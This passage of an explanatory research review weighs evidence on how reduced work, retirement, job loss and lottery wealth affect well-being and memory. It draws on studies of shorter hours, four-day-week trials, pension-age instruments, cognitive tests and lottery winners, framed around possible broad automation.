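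Their main measure was a distress questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, which they reversed so that higher scores meant better mental health.

| Change from unemployment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| To 1–8 hours a week | +1.11 | +0.93 |
| To 36–40 hours a week | +1.78 | +1.16 |

A single day's work thus came with about 60 percent of the full-time gain for men and 80 percent for women. The estimates for very short hours are rough because few people work them. For men, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 points.

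There were exceptions. Men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness or caring for family, showed no clear improvement in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours. For women, life satisfaction rose significantly only at 20 to 24 hours. Among unemployed men, life satisfaction rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale at eight hours or fewer, but this gain faded at around 16 to 24 hours and returned at longer hours. Kamerāde and colleagues attribute the dip to British benefit rules, under which people working more than 16 hours could lose income support.

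The study is observational, and someone who takes a small job may already be recovering from whatever kept them out of work. Kamerāde and colleagues tested for this and found that, in most cases, earlier mental health did not predict later hours. Another limitation is that a person with a one-day job in Britain counts as employed, and most people around them respect employment, so some of the benefit of those eight hours may come from the status of having a job.

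Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that if machines leave too little work, societies should share out the remaining hours rather than rely on a basic income. In a University of Cambridge statement, Kamerāde argued for this even if everyone ended up with a much shorter week. If machines took over four-fifths of a 40-hour week, eight hours would remain for everybody. But the amount of work that keeps people in good spirits may not be enough to maintain their skills, since an engineer who works one day a week gets a fifth of the practice of one who works five.

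### Shorter weeks on full pay

Trials of the four-day week cut hours without cutting wages. The largest so far, published in July 2025, covered 2,896 employees of 141 companies in six countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that each company first spent about eight weeks removing unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before the change. Their well-being was still high twelve months after the start, and more than 90 percent of the companies kept the shorter week.

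According to the news service HealthDay, the researchers also surveyed about 290 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Employees in the trial worked about five hours less a week on average, and those who worked at least eight hours less gained most. Well-being did not improve in the comparison companies, but they were not a close match. New Atlas reports that they were all American and leaned towards nonprofits and social services.

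A bigger problem is that the companies had volunteered. A firm that signs up for a shorter week probably has managers who care about their staff and work that can be reorganised, so the average employer should expect smaller benefits. Employees also knew that positive answers might help them keep their extra day off. The Fortune article *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company that dropped its compulsory four-day week after some employees worked longer days from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays.

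*Reduce or compress?* (Fleming, 2026) avoids the problem of volunteer firms by using a representative British panel. Four-day weeks with fewer hours were also associated with better well-being. Compressed weeks, which fit the usual hours into fewer days, were associated with lower well-being among women unless they had a lot of control over their schedules. This supports the view that people benefit from working less, and that an extra day off does not make up for longer workdays.

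In their panel, Kamerāde and colleagues found no general gain from shorter hours among people with jobs. In the four-day-week trials, by contrast, employers protected pay and redesigned the work. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job explained much of the improvement. People who are already well rested and have no job would gain neither. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 relieves tired workers, but cutting the last eight hours takes away whatever made them valuable.

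### Does it have to be paid work?

These results fit two explanations. People may need paid work, because earning a wage shows that somebody values what they do. Or any structured activity may be enough, provided other people value it. The difference matters because broad automation would end most paid work but need not end choirs, sports clubs or care for elderly neighbours.

Some of the Rohingya results favour paid work. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised something like the survey rounds themselves but had not. Men also felt more valuable to their families when they earned the money than when they were given it. But most workers were willing to continue without a wage, which would be odd if the wage were what made the job worthwhile. They made that choice for a single week, after eight weeks of paid work, in a place with little else to do, so it does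 not prove that they would have gained as much from unpaid work all along. In Marienthal, people's status rose during training, which suggests that recognition can come before wages, though they knew a paid job was waiting.

A fourth group in the refugee trial would have done much to show whether the job's benefit beyond cash came from the activity or from being employed. Its members would receive 450 taka a week regardless of what they did, and would make the same rounds on the same days as the paid workers, but as volunteers. If they did as well as the paid workers, the benefit would come from the activity, and if they did no better than the cash group, it would come from being employed. An intermediate result would show how much each contributes. For example, the index rose 0.15 points more with the job than with cash alone, so if it rose 0.10 points more for the volunteers than for the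 cash group, two-thirds of the difference would be due to the activity.

Neither the Rohingya trial nor the Marienthal programme had such a group, and the British panels and four-day-week trials compare different amounts of paid work. A trial about broad automation would also need to vary whether the activity is useful. The Rohingya refugees believed that aid organisations needed their tallies. In a new trial, some volunteers could do the same rounds knowing that a camera already collects the information. Many people would be in that position if machines could do almost everything better.

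## Retirement, job loss and memory in later life

Retirement is the most common way of leaving work for good, and it is unusually well documented. Surveys in the United States, England and much of Europe give older people the same short memory test about every two years. An interviewer reads out ten nouns, such as lake, car and army, and asks the person to repeat as many as possible, then asks again about five minutes later. The score is the number of words recalled across both attempts, from 0 to 20. People in their early sixties average about 10, with a standard deviation of a little over 3.

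Most research with these scores tests the "use it or lose it" hypothesis that mental abilities fade faster when people don't use them. Rohwedder and Willis (2009), in *Mental Retirement*, suggest two ways retirement could cause this. Home life may require less thought than a job. The decline could also start years before retirement, because people who expect to retire soon have less reason to learn. A 50-year-old American who expects to work until 65 has fifteen years to benefit from learning something new, while an Italian of the same age who expects to stop at 57 has only seven. This is close to Russell's fear that people will stop learning once it no longer benefits them.

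The psychologist Timothy Salthouse reviewed the research on mental exercise in 2006 and called the hypothesis that it slows mental aging "more of an optimistic hope than an empirical reality". He found little sign that mental aging is slower in experts than in amateurs, in chess for example, or slower in some occupations than in others. Rohwedder and Willis reply that retirement changes a person's whole day, so it could matter more than doing crosswords.

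Comparing retired people with workers of the same age cannot show whether retirement harms memory, because people whose memory is failing tend to leave work sooner. Such comparisons can also mislead about depression. Retired people are often more depressed than workers, but Rohwedder and Willis describe a 2002 study in which the economist Kerwin Charles used changes in retirement rules to isolate the effect of retirement. He found that depressed people were more likely to retire and that retirement made them less depressed.

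### How pension ages help

Economists try to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes whether people work and that they assume affects memory in no other way. They usually use the age at which people can draw a pension. Suppose a government lowers that age from 62 to 60 for everyone born after a certain date. An economist can then compare the memory of 61-year-olds born just before and just after that date.

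| | Can draw a pension | Cannot yet draw one |
|---|---|---|
| Share retired | 60% | 20% |
| Average memory score | 9.8 words | 10.0 words |

The effect of retiring is the gap in scores divided by the gap in retirement rates:

(9.8 − 10.0) / (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.2 / 0.40 = −0.5 words

Per hundred people, the group with pensions remembers 20 fewer words in total than the group without. The pension rule led only 40 of those hundred to retire, so if retirement explains the whole difference, those 40 lost half a word each on average. Another 20 in every hundred retire with or without a pension, perhaps because they are ill. They appear in both groups, so they don't affect the difference.

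The method works only if the pension rule affects when people retire and the two groups are alike in everything else. It also assumes that nobody responds to a pension by going back to work. Even then, the result applies only to people who retire because of the rule, since those who would have worked until 70 regardless have no influence on it.

Dividing by a fraction also magnifies mistakes. If the group with pensions would have scored 0.1 words lower anyway because it had slightly less schooling, the estimate would be wrong by 0.25 words. If the rule had moved only 10 people in every hundred, the error would have been a full word.

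### Comparing countries

Rohwedder and Willis applied this method to 2004 data on people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Rates of early retirement differed widely among these countries. Men in their early sixties were 30 to 35 percent less likely to work than men in their early fifties in the United States and Denmark, and 80 to 90 percent less likely in France and Austria.

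The lines fitted to their country averages imply that a country where everybody in the age group could draw an early pension would have 52.3 percentage points more people out of work, and an average score 3.6 words lower, than a country where nobody could. Dividing −3.6 by 0.523 gives a loss of 6.9 words for each additional person out of work. The loss is 4.8 words when the instrument is eligibility for a full pension instead. Rohwedder and Willis's main estimate, from data on individuals, is 4.7 words, or about 1.4 SD.

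A loss that size would be almost half of what the average person in the sample could remember. Rohwedder and Willis cite estimates that fluid ability, which includes memory and abstract reasoning, falls by about 0.8 SD between the ages of 20 and 60. Taken literally, the estimated effect of leaving work is larger than that of forty years of ageing. They acknowledge that the effect is very large, and explain that it covers a long process that may begin on the job and continue for years after retirement. They also counted everyone without paid work as retired, including people who had never had a job.

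Schooling is a more likely explanation for much of the apparent harm. White, Arp and Coe (2025) note in a March draft of their review, *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, that Rohwedder and Willis adjusted only for age, and that later researchers traced much of the apparent harm to differences in education. If older people in countries with early pensions would have scored one word lower anyway because they had less schooling, dividing by 0.523 would turn that one-word gap into almost two words of false harm. Coe and Zamarro also compared European countries but took account of education and family structure, and found no significant effect.

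Rohwedder and Willis object that Coe and Zamarro looked for a sudden change at retirement, but any harm might take years to appear. That is a fair point, but it does not resolve the problem of schooling. With only 13 countries to compare, almost any national difference correlated with early pensions can look like an effect of retirement.

### Following people within countries

Bonsang, Adam and Perelman (2012), in *Does retirement affect cognitive functioning?*, followed older Americans over several years instead of comparing countries. They used the age of eligibility for Social Security, the public pension, as their instrument. They compared each person's scores with that person's earlier ones, so fixed differences such as schooling could not distort the result. They still found that retirement significantly reduced cognitive scores. *The impact of retirement on age related cognitive decline*,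 a systematic review, puts the loss at about 10 percent of memory scores, or one word for someone who remembers ten, and judges it small.

In 2012, Mazzonna and Peracchi, whose work White and colleagues describe in their draft, again studied Europe but also used changes in pension law within each country. After adjusting for education and for people doing better on a test they have taken before, they found that memory declined faster after retirement. Their 2017 study put the loss at 0.06 SD per year of retirement, which would add up to 0.6 SD, or about two words, over ten years. *Retirement and Cognitive Abilities* (Tumino, 2016) also found a decline in Britain, though a weaker one among women in routine jobs.

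These losses are much smaller than the one Rohwedder and Willis reported, and most of them build up gradually. A 2021 study by Schmitz and Westphal found almost no loss at the time of retirement and a loss of about one word after ten years. If the harm builds up this way, studies that test people a year or two after they retire will miss most of it. Bonsang and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, because most of the decline they observed came soon after retirement.

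Slow declines are also harder to attribute to retirement, since each year without work is also a year of ageing. Arnhold (2026), in *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning*, followed 25,876 Europeans between 2004 and 2022 and found losses of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 words per year of retirement in nearly every group. His models also include a term for decline that accelerates with age. This term is strong and clearly different from zero in the models of retirement itself, but when he models years of retirement instead, it shrinks by about four-fifths and could be zero. Either the years without work explain most of the acceleration, or the model cannot separate the two effects and some ordinary ageing is counted as an effect of retirement.

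### Pensions in rural China

Plamen Nikolov and colleagues studied a pension that the Chinese government introduced in rural areas to reduce poverty in old age. It reached some areas before others, so they could compare similar older people with and without access to it. According to Neuroscience News' *Early Retirement Can Accelerate Cognitive Decline*, memory scores fell by up to nearly a fifth of a standard deviation over almost ten years where the pension was available. The largest effect was on delayed recall, the part of the test most closely linked to dementia, and women declined more than men.

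People in the scheme also volunteered less and saw other people less. But some of their health habits improved. They were less likely to drink regularly, and in a related study the team found that people slept better and smoked less. Nikolov suspects that social contact matters more for memory than these habits do, which would explain how people could become healthier but more forgetful. Or people may have withdrawn from social life because their memory was getting worse. Only the pension came from outside, so the comparison cannot show whether the withdrawal caused the memory decline or the reverse.

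The Chinese case resembles broad automation in one useful way, because the government gave a new income to people who had been poor. But the comparison measures the effect of access to the pension, whether or not a person stopped working, and the extra money may have changed people's lives in ways that had little to do with leaving work.

### A study in which retirement helped

Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, found the opposite. They followed 12,811 people in 19 countries who were working in 2014 or 2015, recorded two years later who had retired, and tested everyone's memory two years after that. In their summary, retirees recalled 1.35 more words than workers, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

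The estimate, which is not a difference in actual scores, uses 7,432 people for whom retirement was neither almost certain nor very unlikely. At the start, the retirees recalled an average of 11.0 words and the workers 11.3. Later, the retirees recalled 10.8 and the workers 11.1. Both groups lost 0.2 words, so these averages show no effect of retirement.

The benefit appears only when Sato and colleagues use pension ages as an instrument. A standard regression gives an effect of −0.01 words without the instrument and +0.96 with it. A machine-learning method gives −0.03 without it and +1.35 with it, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 2.4. Sato and colleagues suggest that people in poor health are more likely to retire, which hides the benefit in simpler comparisons. But they had already adjusted for earlier memory scores, illnesses and dozens of other characteristics, so for this explanation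 to hold, something they did not measure would have to lower retirees' scores by well over a word. Alternatively, people who retire because they reach pension age may benefit much more than other retirees, though this is hard to check.

The pension age may also affect memory before people retire. Sato and colleagues cite evidence that people who plan to retire within two years are less likely to be depressed than other workers, and they accept that anticipating retirement in this way could undermine their method. They also rely partly on differences between countries, which caused serious problems for Rohwedder and Willis.

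The finding is weak evidence that retirement improves memory, but better evidence that results depend heavily on the method. Researchers using nearly the same surveys have estimated anything from a loss of almost five words to a gain of more than one. Sato and colleagues' raw averages do make a large, sudden loss unlikely among ordinary retirees in the first few years.

### Who loses and who gains

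White and colleagues conclude that most studies find either cognitive decline after retirement or no effect. A few find that retirement helps people who did manual work or skilled trades. In September 2025 slides on the review, Coe counts 28 studies in which delaying retirement benefited cognition and 4 in which it did not. But this count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. In the March draft, White and colleagues judged only 12 of 42 studies to have a low risk of bias. They also found that researchers who properly accounted for education, sex and poor health before retirement were more likely to report no significant effect.

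Two theories make opposite predictions about which workers' mental abilities decline more after retirement. If people lose the abilities they do not use, an accountant should decline more than someone who spent forty years at a conveyor belt, because the accountant gives up more mental exercise. The theory of cognitive reserve predicts that the accountant will decline less, because years of demanding work have made her brain better at coping with damage.

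The evidence on occupation does not clearly favour either theory. Mazzonna and Peracchi found that people leaving very physically demanding jobs gained half a standard deviation immediately. In the United States, Coe and colleagues used employers' offers of early retirement as their instrument and found benefits for blue-collar workers and no effect on white-collar workers. Both results fit the idea that some jobs leave people too tired or too short of time for more stimulating activities. But in Japan, men who had done complex work, especially with data, declined less after retiring, as the theory of reserve predicts. Sato and colleagues also found larger benefits among professionals than among manual workers.

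Arnhold used people's work histories from age 15 to 50 instead of a single job. The table describes his estimates for some of the groups in words. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically different from zero at the usual threshold.

| Main pattern of work, ages 15 to 50 | Effect of retiring | Effect of each year retired |
|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time, more complex jobs | −0.25 | −0.09* |
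| Men, full-time, less complex jobs | −0.53* | −0.09* |
| Men, part-time | +0.88* | +0.02 |
| Women, full-time, more complex jobs | +0.40* | −0.05* |
| Women, full-time, less complex jobs | +0.24 | −0.08* |
| Women, long period of homemaking | +0.23 | −0.07* |

Men in simpler jobs recalled about half a word fewer after they retired. This seems to conflict with the gains other studies found among manual workers, although simple jobs are not always physical. The gain for women in complex jobs disappeared when Arnhold looked only at women who had been retired for at least a year. The part-time group contains only 186 men, so their large gain may not be typical.

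Results for men and women also vary from country to country. Researchers in Australia found a significant decline only among men. A US study found a significant decline in overall cognition only among women, though memory declined in both sexes. Arnhold cites a Chinese study in which retirement helped men and harmed women. White and colleagues doubt that biology explains such differences. Women of these generations more often worked part-time, interrupted their careers or went on running a household after retirement, so retirement changed their daily lives differently from men's.

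National differences are just as hard to explain. Coe reports especially strong effects in the United States and South Korea, and faster decline after retirement in Mediterranean and Eastern Europe than in Western Europe. A study of Japanese workers casts some doubt on the idea that a little work protects the mind. Full retirement had no effect on their cognition, and neither did moving to a part-time job with a new employer. Only those who stayed on part-time with their old employer declined.

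### Job loss before retirement age

In *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026) studied mainly American men aged 51 to 64. They used each area's mix of industries to predict changes in local employment, and compared these predictions with cognitive scores from a national survey between 1996 and 2018. If the car industry shrinks nationally, for example, an area with many car workers will probably lose jobs for reasons unrelated to its residents' memory. Men's scores declined more in areas where demand for workers fell. The method worked poorly for women because these local changes did little to predict whether they had jobs.

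*Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline*, the researchers' own summary, gives an example of the size of the effect. Between the ages of 51 and 61, men's employment rate falls by 18 percentage points. Halving that fall would keep another 9 men in every hundred at work and raise the average cognitive score by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as the average man's score declines over the same ten years.

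It sounds modest until one asks what it implies for those nine men. If the whole benefit came from their own jobs, each would have to gain

0.1 / 0.09 ≈ 1.1 SD

A loss of that size would move a man from the middle of the population to about the 13th percentile. It would equal about eleven decades of ageing at the rate these men experienced in their fifties. Mazzonna and Peracchi's estimate of 0.06 SD per year implies about half that loss after a decade without work, and Schmitz and Westphal's implies less than a third.

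*Late-Career Unemployment and Cognitive Abilities* (Freise, Schmitz and Westphal, 2022) provides a more direct check. It compares 3,183 Europeans who lost their jobs between the ages of 50 and 65 with 19,435 people who stayed employed, matched by age, sex, country and year. The largest difference over about eight years was 0.2 words, or roughly 0.06 SD, which appeared after four years and was gone after six. The results were similar for 623 people whose workplace had closed, for tests of numeracy and verbal fluency, and in American and English data. These findings make it very hard to believe that losing a job has an effect of 1.1 SD. They don't rule out harm from a decade out of work, because the typical spell of unemployment lasted only 1.3 years and many people found new jobs.

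A more plausible explanation is that local decline also harms people who keep their jobs. When a factory closes, wages and house prices may fall, healthier people may move away, and doctors' surgeries and clubs may struggle to stay open. Suppose ten years without work lowers a man's memory score by 0.3 SD. Nine such men in every hundred would lower the area's average by only 0.027 SD, leaving almost three-quarters of the 0.1 SD unexplained. Such wider harm would violate the instrument's central assumption, that the local job market affects memory only through whether a man works. The timing gives this explanation some support. Men in the areas with the weakest job growth started their fifties with the same scores as everyone else, and the gap widened most as they reached the ages at which many men retire anyway.

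Researchers could test this by studying only men who worked throughout. If their memory also declined faster in shrinking areas than in growing ones, something besides their own employment must explain the difference.

Neumark told Fortune (2026) that the results are a reason to think about the consequences of "a really large-scale decline in employment". They are relevant even if most of the harm comes from local decline, because broad automation would affect whole towns at once. But the remedy depends on the cause. A government that shared out the income from automation could prevent much of the harm if men lose memory because their town becomes poorer and its services close, but if they lose it because they have no work, only work or something like it will help.

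### Health and well-being in retirement

*Impact of retirement transition on health, well-being and health behaviours* (2025), an overview listed among the European Commission's publications, combined the findings of 15 systematic reviews and found no single effect of retirement on health. Retired people with higher incomes, more education or better jobs generally had better mental health and exercised more. Those with fewer advantages were more likely to decline physically and mentally, sit for longer and develop heart problems. The evidence on cognition and lifespan was mixed.

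A retired lawyer with savings and a garden probably has a better chance of doing well than a retired cleaner with a bad back. People like the lawyer also tend to be healthier before they retire, so retirement does not explain all of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that average results from today's pensioners would be a poor guide to a society that left most people without work and with little money.

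The reason for retiring probably matters too. *Depressive Symptomatology in Early Retirees Associated With Reason for Retirement* notes that most studies of early retirement do not separate people who chose it from those who were ill or lost their jobs. Hetschko and colleagues found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, because being unemployed had been worse than being retired.

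The overview mainly measures illness, mental health, mortality and habits such as exercise and smoking, so it offers little evidence on whether retired people keep a sense of purpose. Records of how they spend their time give only a rough idea of this. White and colleagues' draft cites American figures for 2023 showing that retired people aged 65 to 74 had nearly seven hours of leisure a day. People of that age watched about four hours of television. Some also spent more time caring for others. Such a day may be pleasant, but it involves little of the organising and making promises that Rousse thinks people need to practise.

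### What a word list can measure

Recalling ten nouns is a useful test of ageing. In one American survey, a drop of a fifth in the score predicted dementia in 70 percent of cases. The test measures fluid ability, which is already declining by the mid-twenties. Crystallised ability, meaning knowledge and vocabulary, peaks at about 35 and then declines very slowly, according to estimates that Rohwedder and Willis cite.

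Expert judgement depends heavily on this more durable kind of ability. An engineer who notices that a pressure reading makes no sense is drawing on thirty years of similar readings, and she might still notice it even if she forgot "lake" and "army" in the recall test. She could also remember all ten words and no longer know how the current equipment works. A change of one word over ten years is therefore weak evidence of whether she could still check a machine's decisions, and tests of job skills in working-age adults are a better guide.

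Almost everyone in these studies was over 50 and had worked for decades. Women in Ireland are a partial exception, because a legal rule known as the marriage bar once made them give up their jobs when they married. Many left paid work long before retirement age and never returned. Mosca and Wright, in *Is retirement detrimental to later-life cognition?*, found that women who had been out of work for longer had lower cognitive scores in old age, but the effect was small. This is some of the most reassuring evidence available because the women were out of paid work for so long, although they had homes and often children to look after.

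The theory of cognitive reserve implies that people who never have a demanding job would reach old age with less protection than today's pensioners, whose years at work helped to build it. The harm might not appear until the first generation to grow up under broad automation reached its sixties or seventies, and by then few people who had spent their lives working would be left for comparison.

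## Lottery winners

Unlike unemployment or retirement, a lottery prize reduces or removes the need for a job without taking the job away. Winners can therefore show what people do, and how they feel, when they receive a lot of money they did not work for and can choose whether to keep working.

### Why a prize draw resembles a randomised trial

People who buy lottery tickets differ from people who don't, and those who buy more tickets are more likely to win. But among people with the same number of tickets in the same draw, chance alone decides who wins. If researchers know how many tickets each person held, they can compare winners and losers much as they would the groups in a randomized trial. The prizes are also far larger than any research budget could pay.

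In the best-known lottery study, published in 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, whom they found through the phone book. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and people still cite the result as evidence that winning does not increase happiness.

The study was too small to support that claim. With 22 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is about

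√(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.30 SD

The winners would have had to be about 0.6 SD happier for the difference to be statistically significant. That is nearly twice the average gap in well-being that Gedikli and colleagues found between unemployed people and others, so a study of this size would probably have missed the harm of unemployment too. The people from the phone book may also have differed from lottery players in ways that affect happiness.

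In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018) converted Brickman and colleagues' Illinois result to a common scale and got a gain of 0.014 SD in happiness per $100,000. Their own, much larger study found a gain of 0.016 SD. Brickman and colleagues' estimate may therefore have been about right, and the mistake was to treat an uncertain result as proof of no effect. Small studies can also overstate the effect. On the same scale, a British study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged under $9,000, implies an implausible improvement in mental health of almost 3 SD per $100,000.

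### What the Swedish players reported

Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw. Some had played Kombi, a monthly subscription lottery. The researchers matched each winner of a large Kombi prize with four non-winners of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets. Other players in the survey had won a place on a television show through a scratch card called Triss. On the show, a second draw gave them either a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000 or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. Since everyone on the show had won their place by chance, the researchers could compare people who drew large prizes with people who drew small ones.

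The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so people were less likely to answer as they thought a winner should. About 69 percent responded, and prize size did not affect whether they did. The researchers published their analysis plan before they received the data, so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards.

| Outcome | Effect of $100,000, in SD | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
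| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The effects on happiness and mental health could be zero, and both are clearly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. The mental health questions come closest to measuring day-to-day mood, because they are about how often people have recently had good and bad feelings. Winning the lottery affected how people judged their lives more than how they felt, and Knabe and colleagues found a similar pattern among unemployed Germans.

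Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from feeling better about money. When Lindqvist and colleagues held financial satisfaction constant, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73 percent. Winners were not clearly more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, homes or neighbourhoods, and the effect on satisfaction with their spare time was borderline.

The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD, more than in the whole sample. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the effect grows. Because nobody in the survey had won within the previous five years, it could have missed a brief rise in happiness soon after the win.

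If the effect is proportional to the prize, $1 million would raise life satisfaction by ten times 0.037, or 0.37 SD. The SD in this sample was 1.93 points on the scale from 0 to 10, so the gain would be

0.37 × 1.93 ≈ 0.7 points

with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.2. Spread over twenty years, $1 million would provide about $60,000 a year, in a sample where the median household had $47,000 to live on. So more than doubling a typical household's income would raise life satisfaction by about as much as unemployment lowers it.

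Only eight people in the survey had won more than $1 million, and the last dollar of a large prize probably matters less than the first. The median household in the sample could expect roughly $1.37 million over the rest of its life without the prize. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of lifetime income, and the estimate of 0.037 SD mainly reflects prizes of around $400,000, a $1 million prize would add about 0.6 points for such a household. Under these assumptions, the proportional estimate is only a little too high.

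The monthly prizes are the most similar to a basic income, but only lump-sum winners showed clear gains in well-being. However, the monthly prizes were larger on average, which could lower the estimated effect per dollar, and the difference between the two groups was one of only two significant results in twenty such comparisons. Trials of monthly payments test a basic income more directly.

### How much winners cut back on work

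Swedish winners worked a little less for many years. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) estimates that people give up about 11 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar they win. In a later version, the average is about 8 cents, ranging from 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 to 4 cents for someone who wins at 60, when few working years remain. A prize of about $140,000 reduced working time by 1.3 hours a week and lowered the share of people with jobs by 2 percentage points. Winners did not become more likely to change employer or occupation.

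The American estimate looks much larger. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, used the tax records of 90,731 working-age people who had won at least $30,000. The records do not show how many tickets people bought, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years, assuming that the timing of a win is luck. They converted each prize into a yearly income for the rest of the winner's life. Households earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income in a year.

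The Swedish figure of 11 cents and the American figure of 52 cents measure different things. A woman who wins $100,000 at 50, expects to live to 80 and spreads the money evenly has an extra $3,333 a year, ignoring interest. If she earns 50 cents less for each of those dollars, which is the American measure, her earnings fall by $1,667 a year until she retires at 65. Over those fifteen years she gives up $25,000, or 25 cents for each dollar of the prize, which is the Swedish measure.

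The American and later Swedish figures differ partly because the Swedish one covers only the winner's own earnings after tax, while the American one covers the whole household's earnings before tax. Golosov and colleagues compared household earnings before tax in both countries and found that they fell each year by $2.34 per $100 won in the United States and $1.31 in Sweden. Americans still seem to cut back more, but less than twice as much as Swedes, rather than the five times implied by the headline figures.

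For each dollar of unearned income, American winners in the top quarter by income earned 67 cents less, while those in the bottom quarter earned 31 cents less. But poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working altogether. Some winners who stayed employed moved to lower-paying firms, and Golosov and colleagues suggest that they accepted lower pay for more pleasant jobs.

### Who stops working altogether

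In the American tax records, each $100,000 won lowered the winner's chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points on average. The effect per dollar shrinks as prizes grow, so multiplying that figure by ten would overstate the effect of a $1 million prize. Surveys of people who won large prizes are more useful here, though they cover far fewer people.

Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa for *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. The 117 people they analysed had won $3.63 million on average. Only 17 of them, or 14.5 percent, had stopped working for good, while 63 percent stayed full-time with the same employer. One 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that the prize would not change his working habits. Those who continued working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the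 17 who stopped.

In other surveys, too, larger prizes lead more people to quit, but the share who quit varies widely. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the sociologist Roy Kaplan in which nearly 80 percent of people who won $1 million quit, compared with about 25 percent of those who won $50,000. In Kaplan's 1987 survey of 576 winners, only one in four of those who won at least $1 million stopped working, and nobody who won less than $50,000 did. Differences in who replied may explain some of this variation. Only 16 percent of the winners Arvey and colleagues reached returned the questionnaire, and those who had quit and moved away may have been the least likely to answer. When Gallup asked American workers in 2013 what they would do if they won $10 million, 31 percent expected to stop working.

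Arvey and colleagues found that when the prize was large enough to live on, winners who cared more about work were more likely to keep working. They asked winners how important work was in their lives, including whether they agreed that "life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Among small winners, the answers had little to do with who quit, presumably because few could afford to. People who liked their jobs were also less likely to quit. But the researchers asked these questions after the win, in some cases more than a decade later, and people may have come to value work less after leaving it.

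European winners were more likely to take a break from work or shorten their hours than to stop working for good. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports that in a 2005 survey of Swedish winners, fewer than 12 percent had quit, about 24 percent had taken full-time unpaid leave, 16 percent had reduced their hours, and 62 percent had done none of these. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* found that Dutch winners also worked shorter hours but that few left the workforce. Most of the change was among young single people without children.

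Much less is known about what people do after they stop working. In the Ohio and Iowa survey, 6 percent had stopped and later gone back to work, and 10 percent had started a business. The American tax records suggest most such businesses are small. An extra $100,000 made employees slightly more likely to become self-employed and earn $15,000 or less from it, but no more likely to earn above that. Older winners tended to leave work for longer. Among Americans aged 62 to 64, each $100,000 raised both the share who left for at least a year and the share who left for at least five years by about 5 percentage points.

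Arvey and colleagues do not report how the 17 people who quit spent their time. They might have been running a parish council or watching television all day, and that difference matters more to the question of enfeeblement than how many people quit.

### Wealth without worklessness

So few lottery winners stop working that the average effect of a prize on well-being is almost entirely an effect of wealth. In Sweden, a prize of $100,000 leads about 1.4 in every 100 winners to leave work. If each of them became a full point less satisfied with life, a larger loss than Layard and De Neve's typical figure for unemployment, average life satisfaction would fall by only 0.014 points. The total effect of the prize is a gain of about 0.07 points. Leaving work could therefore be very bad for the people who do it and still barely change the average.

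Comparing winners who quit with winners who kept working would not isolate the effect of leaving work. Although prizes are random, winners choose whether to quit, and those who do are older and like their jobs less. Researchers also cannot use the prize as an instrumental variable for leaving work, as they do with pension ages, because a prize also makes people richer.

Winners also become richer than the people around them. If part of their satisfaction comes from having more than their neighbours, a payment to everyone would produce less of it. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of absolute and relative wealth with their data. A winner who leaves work also has an explanation that other people readily accept, and can usually look for another job if free time turns out to be dull. Under broad automation, most people would not have unusual luck to explain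 why they don't work, and would have no job to go back to.

None of the main studies of well-being and work described here tested memory, reasoning or job skills. Their closest measure of skill is pay. Cesarini and colleagues estimated that a prize of about $140,000 lowered winners' full-time-equivalent wage by about 0.6 percent. That drop could easily be due to chance, and it might only mean that winners stopped seeking promotions. Researchers could easily give the Swedish players the ten-word memory test, but so few players are out of work because of their prize that the test would mostly measure the effect of money on memory rather than the effect of not working.

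## Basic income trials and permanent dividends

A lottery prize usually comes all at once, and most winners already have a job. Basic income trials pay smaller amounts every month, often to people with very little money. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, helped fund one of the largest trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) recount in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* that in 2016 he suggested new technology might make a universal basic income necessary, and wanted smaller tests first.

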